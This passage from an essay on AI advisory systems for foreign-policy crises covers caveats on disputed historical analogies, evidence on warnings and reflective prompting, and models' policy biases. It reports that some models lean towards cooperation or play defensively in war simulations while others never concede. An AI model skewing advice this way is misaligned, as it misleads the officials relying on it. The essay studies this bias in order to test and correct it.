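Decision-makers need a clear recommendation, and a survey of historians' opinions can make it hard to find. The simplest solution is for the advisor to put the recommendation first and mention only disputes that could change it. In the blockade memo, the dispute over Kennedy's offer takes one sentence. The Taiwan exercise offers some evidence that experts want reasons as well as a recommendation, but it doesn't show that they want to read about historians' disagreements. Reasons also take time to weigh, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that people in a crisis would have to spend precious time weighing and authenticating what an AI system gives them.

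A model required to report disagreement can limit itself to disputes that have serious published support and that its advice depends on. This limit answers another objection, that the model would never stop because someone disputes every historical case. The argument for the limit rests on reasoning about what a reader needs, not on an experiment. The model must also judge which disputes qualify, and it may dismiss a serious minority view or take a crank seriously.

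Readers may also learn to ignore caveats, especially if every memo contains the same one. Some evidence suggests that a specific warning works. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing. The comparison group barely responded to the difference. But the warning was about the adviser's reliability, so the experiment can't show how officials would respond to a note that historians dispute an analogy.

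Making readers think for themselves may make them less attentive. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) compared a model that gave answers with one that encouraged people to reflect. When participants had to use the model, 65 percent finished attentively with the reflective one and 70 percent with the one that gave answers, though median completion times were almost identical. When using the model was optional, the figure was 83 percent, partly because people spent less time waiting for replies. A ministry should therefore keep warnings few and specific, and check whether its own staff act on them.

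The most serious objection is that a model made cautious about the Munich analogy may underestimate a real aggressor. Some models already lean towards caution in some settings. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* found a strong preference for cooperation, and warned that this may not suit a period of great-power rivalry. In a simulated conflict over Taiwan, people tried to raise the stakes while the AI played defensively, according to *Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. But the models in Payne's nuclear simulations never made a concession. A general instruction to be more cautious could therefore correct one model and make another worse.

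The instructions should demand the same scrutiny of analogies that favour restraint, such as July 1914 and Vietnam. A model should have to justify comparing an adversary to the frightened governments of 1914, just as it should have to justify a comparison to Hitler. Testers should include crises in which the adversary plainly intends to go further, and check whether the revised instructions make the model miss the signs. This reply is also an argument about good design, and no experimental results support it yet.

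Alexander's question can help a government notice that it has misjudged an aggressor. In September 1938, Chamberlain's government could have asked what would show that Hitler wanted more than the German-speaking borderlands. The occupation of Prague in March 1939 showed this, but by then Germany had Czechoslovakia's weapons and factories. So a model that recommends waiting for evidence should also estimate what the adversary could gain in the meantime.
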